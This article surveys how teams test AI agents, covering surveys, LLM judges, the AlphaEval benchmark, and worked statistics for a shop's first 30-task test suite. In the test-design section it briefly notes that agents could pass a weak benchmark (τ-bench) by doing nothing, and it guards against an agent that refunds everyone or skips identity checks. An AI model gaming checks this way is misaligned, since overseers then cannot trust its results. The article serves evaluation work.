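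Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with known correct answers. They used methods such as user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get the old version of an agent and others get the new one. Four of the other five teams built their sets from existing material, such as support tickets, system logs and old test cases, and the fifth created its set from scratch with the help of experts.

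The survey asked which methods people used to check their agents' output. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 74% | 23 of 31 |
| LLM judge | 52% | 16 of 31 |
| Fixed rules, such as syntax checks | 42% | 13 of 31 |
| Comparison with a trusted source | 39% | 12 of 31 |

Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one. The counts for LLM judges and fixed rules differ by three people. The 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random. It wasn't, because the researchers found participants through their professional networks and at events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

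According to the paper's abstract, 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so we can't tell from their answers which one they relied on most. "Human review" also covers both medical professionals testing a healthcare agent before release and an engineer deciding whether to carry out a repair an agent has suggested. The engineer's decision protects the live system, but the team can calculate a success rate only if someone records these decisions.

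Twelve of the 16 respondents who used an LLM judge also used human review, as did every interviewed team that had a judge. In a typical setup, the judge rates each response, the software accepts those above a threshold, and a person handles the rest. People also read a fixed share of the accepted responses, such as 5%, to check whether the judge is still reliable.

### What keeps teams from building a test set

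Some fields have no public data to start from. In insurance underwriting, for example, teams had to write their test cases by hand with experts and future users.

Expert labelling is also slow. One team spent months on its first 40 or so scenarios, each with an environment, a problem and a solution. It needed another six months to reach about 100.

Tasks can differ between clients. A team that builds voice agents could easily test the core features, but most of its work went into each client's own tools, products and style of dialogue. A full benchmark would have needed a version for every client.

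Sometimes the true result arrives too late to help evaluate the agent. If an agent that handles insurance makes a mistake, the team may not discover it until the insurer loses money or a patient waits too long for an approval. By then, the team may have changed the agent several times.

Teams also can't check many results with a program. A coding team can compile the code and run its tests, but there is no similar check for a conversation with an employee about a personnel matter. Three teams tried to add their agents to the automated tests they already used for ordinary software. They had trouble because an agent can respond differently each time, and they couldn't use code to determine which responses were acceptable.

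Even a team that has results may not know what to do with them. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in early 2025 who work on products built with language models, and 17 described this problem. One interviewee asked developers what they would do about a score of 0.5 for "groundedness", which measures whether answers are supported by the customer's documents. The best answer they gave was "monitor for trends". A low score can come from the instructions, the document search, the model or a combination of these. The interviews weren't limited to agents, but an agent has even more parts that can fail. A team that can't act on a score has little reason to spend months on labelling.

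### Surveys since then

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products in December 2025 and January 2026. After changing the model or its instructions, 63% had low confidence that the new version was better. About 26% had no explicit criteria for evaluation, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The 26% represents seven firms, mostly young, and all 27 had ties to one startup accelerator. The published answer categories also combine low confidence with a lack of reliable evaluation, so the survey can't show that one causes the other, although this is plausible.

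LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is a much larger survey, with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025. 89% of respondents had software to record what their agents did, but only 52% ran evaluations on test sets. Among those with agents in production, 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells software for both recording and evaluation, and respondents chose to take part in the public survey, which could have biased the results. Still, the gap between recording and evaluation makes sense, because a team can install recording software without deciding what counts as a correct result.

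| Study | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 20 teams | Tasks with known correct answers | 25% |
| LangChain | 1,340 people | Evaluations on test sets | 52% |
| Lu and colleagues | 27 companies | Structured test sets with automated grading | 11% |

The shares differ partly because the surveys used different definitions. Another third of the companies in the *AlphaEval* survey had a few sample cases that someone inspected by hand, and some of LangChain's respondents may have counted such cases as a test set.

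The newest evidence comes from people who build coding agents. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 of them between February and May 2026 and surveyed 80 more. They found that teams increasingly define the evaluation early and use it to guide development. This was one of five changes in the study, and at least 71% of survey respondents agreed with each. However, respondents who agree that practice is changing may not have a test set themselves, and coding is the field where automated tests are easiest to write. The study also describes a new risk that teams start to treat a test as the standard of correctness simply because it exists.

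### Whether manual checks are a problem

Anthropic's engineers think many teams wait too long to build tests. In their experience, teams believe they need hundreds of tasks, but 20 to 50 simple ones drawn from real failures are enough to start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small set can detect. Waiting also makes the work harder, because the team has to infer the success criteria from a system already in use. Manual testing usually stops being enough when users report that the agent has become worse and nobody can check whether they are right.

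This advice suits a kitchen shop whose refunds appear in a database. It helps less when each task takes a lot of expert work to create. The team that spent months on about 40 scenarios was slowed by that work, not by misjudging how many scenarios it needed, since 40 is within Anthropic's recommended range.

Pan and colleagues see simple methods and human oversight as a deliberate choice. In their survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. If an engineer has to approve every repair, an occasional bad suggestion does little harm. But this is a better reason to require human approval than to go without a test set. The teams' accounts suggest that several wanted a benchmark but couldn't build one. An engineer also can't tell from approving individual suggestions whether the agent's next version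 will make better ones.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, think the step limits reflect what models could do. In December 2025, they tested models on 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated computer-parts shop, and the best one failed about 40%. Models have improved a lot since. Better models may let companies relax the limits, but an insurer will still need another source of correct answers for its test cases.

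Van der Maden and colleagues see informal checks as a necessary response to how language models behave. Twelve of their participants began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and judged it by feel. Some were quite systematic. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud and scored each out of ten in a spreadsheet.

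Manual reading is a good way to discover what matters, including problems nobody would have thought to test for. It is less suited to showing that a change broke nothing, because someone has to repeat the same checks after every edit. It works well alongside tests if the reader writes down what was wrong, since the note can then become a test.

### The vendors' maturity stages

Companies that sell evaluation software often describe a series of stages for teams to work through. Bhavsar's guide for Splunk has five:

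1. A general LLM judge grades the agent.
2. Experts correct the judge.
3. A small, cheap model trained on the experts' labels takes over the grading.
4. The grader blocks bad responses before they reach users.
5. Failures in production lead to new labels and rules.

The guide says that the small model makes grading 100 times cheaper and that unchanged tests go out of date within weeks. It cites no study for these claims or for its accuracy ranges for judges. It also encourages readers to buy an evaluation platform instead of building one.

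*The maturity phases of running evals* (Hetzel, 2026), written for Braintrust, another vendor, describes four stages of evaluation. A team first records human verdicts, then turns them into automatic graders. As the agent gains tools, the team checks individual tool calls, and later it uses advanced techniques such as recreating the past state of outside systems. Hetzel says the stages overlap and bases them on customers' experience, but gives no figures.

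In Splunk's account, teams start with a judge and bring in experts to correct it, while in Braintrust's they start with people's verdicts and build the judge from them. Neither vendor shows that teams do better by following its order. LangChain's survey comes closest to measuring progress. It found that 30% of all respondents did no evaluation, compared with 23% of those with agents in production, but teams that evaluate may be more likely to reach production in the first place.

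Some of the advice is useful even without data. Hetzel suggests running about ten inputs through a new agent and having someone who knows the work mark each output as good or bad, with a written reason. This takes an hour or two, and the reasons show what a later grader should look for.

### How AlphaEval turns a company's requirement into a test

Lu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 94 tasks with seven companies, following four steps:

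1. **Choose a partner.** The company needs real tasks, experts who can judge the results, and data that it is willing to share.
2. **Work out the requirement.** The company demonstrates its workflow, and both sides agree on a part that can be tested separately. Experts supply or check the correct result.
3. **Write the task.** Each task consists of an instruction, the input files, settings such as a time limit, and a grading program, with a reference answer where one exists.
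4. **Test the test.** The researchers run strong agents on the task and ask the company whether the grades match what its customers would accept. This took three or four rounds per company.

The second step took about a month per company. One partner, which works on clinical trials, first asked for an agent to convert Word documents into a structured data format. The meetings revealed that the agent also had to identify the trial's phase, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to fields on a form and check the constraints. The partners discussed narrowing the task to calculating the permitted dates for patient visits, which was the hardest part of the reasoning.

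The 94 tasks came from seven companies, and each month of meetings produced about 13 tasks on average. This supports Anthropic's view that a small set of tasks is achievable, but it also shows how much discussion a single task can require.

*AlphaEval* keeps the companies' vague wording and unstated constraints because real requests contain them. Anthropic instead advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task. Both can be right, depending on what is missing. An agent can reasonably be expected to know the rules of a clinical trial if they are in the files, but it can't know a preference that a manager has never expressed. A test that requires such knowledge has the same fault as the over-strict tests in SWE-bench.

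The hiring tasks show how hard it is to tell these cases apart. In one, the agent reads 24 CVs and picks six candidates, and the grader compares them with the people the company chose to interview. If the company also chose six, random picks would match 1.5 of them on average, for an F1 score of 25%. No agent averaged above 39 out of 100 on the hiring tasks. The agents may have judged the candidates badly, or the company's decisions may have depended on information that wasn't in the CVs.

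The table shows the overall scores of the five models tested in more than one product. Each score is an average across six fields of work and includes partial credit, so it isn't a success rate.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.41 | 53.45 | 61.31 | 61.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.47 | 47.59 | 54.91 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.78 | not tested | 49.92 | not tested |
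| GLM-5 | 48.70 | 49.85 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.90 | 43.09 | not tested | not tested |

Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, and most of the gap came from finance, software and healthcare tasks. The researchers conclude that the scaffold matters as much as the model. But the scaffold's effect depended on the model. For the three models other than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the choice of scaffold changed the score by only about one point, while scores within Claude Code ranged over 25 points across models.

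The researchers ran Opus 4.6 in Claude Code three times and reported a 95% confidence interval of ±1.83 points. That figure is the standard deviation of the three runs, and the correct interval is about ±4.5 points. The small lead over Cursor and GitHub Copilot could therefore be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the 11-point gap to Codex, although Codex was run only once. Opus 4.6 was also the LLM judge, which may have helped it against other models but doesn't explain why the same model scored differently in two products.

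### A first suite of 30 tasks

Suppose the kitchen shop has been checking its support agent by hand and now wants a first test suite. It writes 30 tasks based on customer complaints and the checks that staff already make before each release.

| Type of request | Tasks | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Refund is due | 10 | One refund of the right amount |
| Refund is not allowed | 6 | No refund, and the ticket marked as refused |
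| Change to an order | 6 | The requested change and no other |
| Customer fails the identity check | 4 | No change, and the ticket passed to staff |
| Question about a delivery | 4 | The right date in the reply |

The shop includes requests that the agent must refuse, so that it doesn't reward an agent that refunds everyone. It also requires a marked ticket, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing, as it could on τ-bench. An employee solves each task once to confirm that it is possible and that the grader accepts a correct solution. The code also checks that `verify_identity` succeeded before each refund.

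The shop should run the current agent on the suite before changing anything. It picked many of these tasks because the agent had failed them once, but some of those failures may have been bad luck. If the agent normally succeeds on a task four times out of five, it will probably pass next time even if the change had no effect. Because the shop picked so many tasks the agent had failed, the suite score also doesn't estimate how many customers the agent serves correctly.

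Suppose the current agent passes 18 tasks and a new version passes 21. The shop compares them by looking at the tasks whose result changed. If the new version were no better or worse, each changed result would be equally likely to be a new success or a new failure. The table shows how many new successes it would take for the result to have less than a 5% chance of happening by luck alone.

| Tasks that newly fail | New successes needed | Net improvement |
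|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 points |
| 1 | 8 | 23 points |
| 2 | 10 | 27 points |

A rise from 18 to 21 is therefore not convincing. The suite can detect large changes, such as adding a rule about partial refunds whose absence had caused eight failures, but it probably won't detect a small improvement in wording.

With the success rates from the earlier example (90% on half the tasks and 30% on the rest), running each of these 30 requests five times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 20 points to about 9. Repeated trials also help reveal new intermittent faults. If a change makes a reliable task fail 30% of the time, one trial has a 30% chance of revealing the fault, and five trials have an 83% chance.

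Once the agent passes a task reliably, the team can move that task to a regression set and add harder ones in its place. Even one new failure in the regression set is worth reading.

The shop should add an LLM judge when it finds a problem that code can't check, such as customers complaining that refusals are confusing. By then, staff should have labelled enough replies, with reasons, to calibrate the judge. More step checks become useful when the team can see that tasks fail but not where. If six failed refunds all began with the agent finding the wrong order, the shop knows to fix the order search first. Many of van der Maden's participants lacked this kind of information.

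### Monitoring and A/B tests

Thirty tasks can't cover everything customers will ask. Even if they were a random sample of requests, a fault that affects one request in 100 would have a 26% chance of appearing among them. The shop therefore needs to monitor the agent from the first real customer.

Code can check every conversation for refunds without an identity check, repeated failed calls, and promises of a refund with no matching payment. For the rest, the shop could copy the setup that Pan and colleagues describe, in which a judge passes doubtful replies to staff and people also read 5% of the accepted ones. With 200 conversations a day, that is about ten to read. If 1% of the accepted conversations contain a serious mistake, staff will find one roughly every ten days, which is slow but useful for adding tasks that the suite lacks.

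A test built from a real conversation has to restore the database as it was when the customer wrote. If the shop replays the request about the broken kettle a week later against the current database, the refund is already there, and a good agent should refuse to pay again. The test must also use a copy of the database so that no real money moves. Hetzel suggests storing the original database state with the recorded conversation, but describes the problem as only partly solved when an agent depends on outside systems.

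The shop should also run the suite on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing. Lyu and colleagues found that a provider's update to a model can alter how an agent plans and uses tools. Some teams in the study by Pan and colleagues kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades had broken their agents.

An A/B test can show whether a new version helps customers, whereas the suite gives only indirect evidence. It needs a lot of traffic and exposes customers to any new mistakes, so a version should pass the regression set first. Suppose 10% of customers contact the shop again within a week about the same problem, and the shop hopes to reduce this to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, it needs about 3,200 conversations with each version, which takes 32 days if 200 conversations a day are split evenly between the two. Detecting a reduction to 5% would take only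 about 430 per version, which the shop could collect in five days, plus a week to see who contacts it again.
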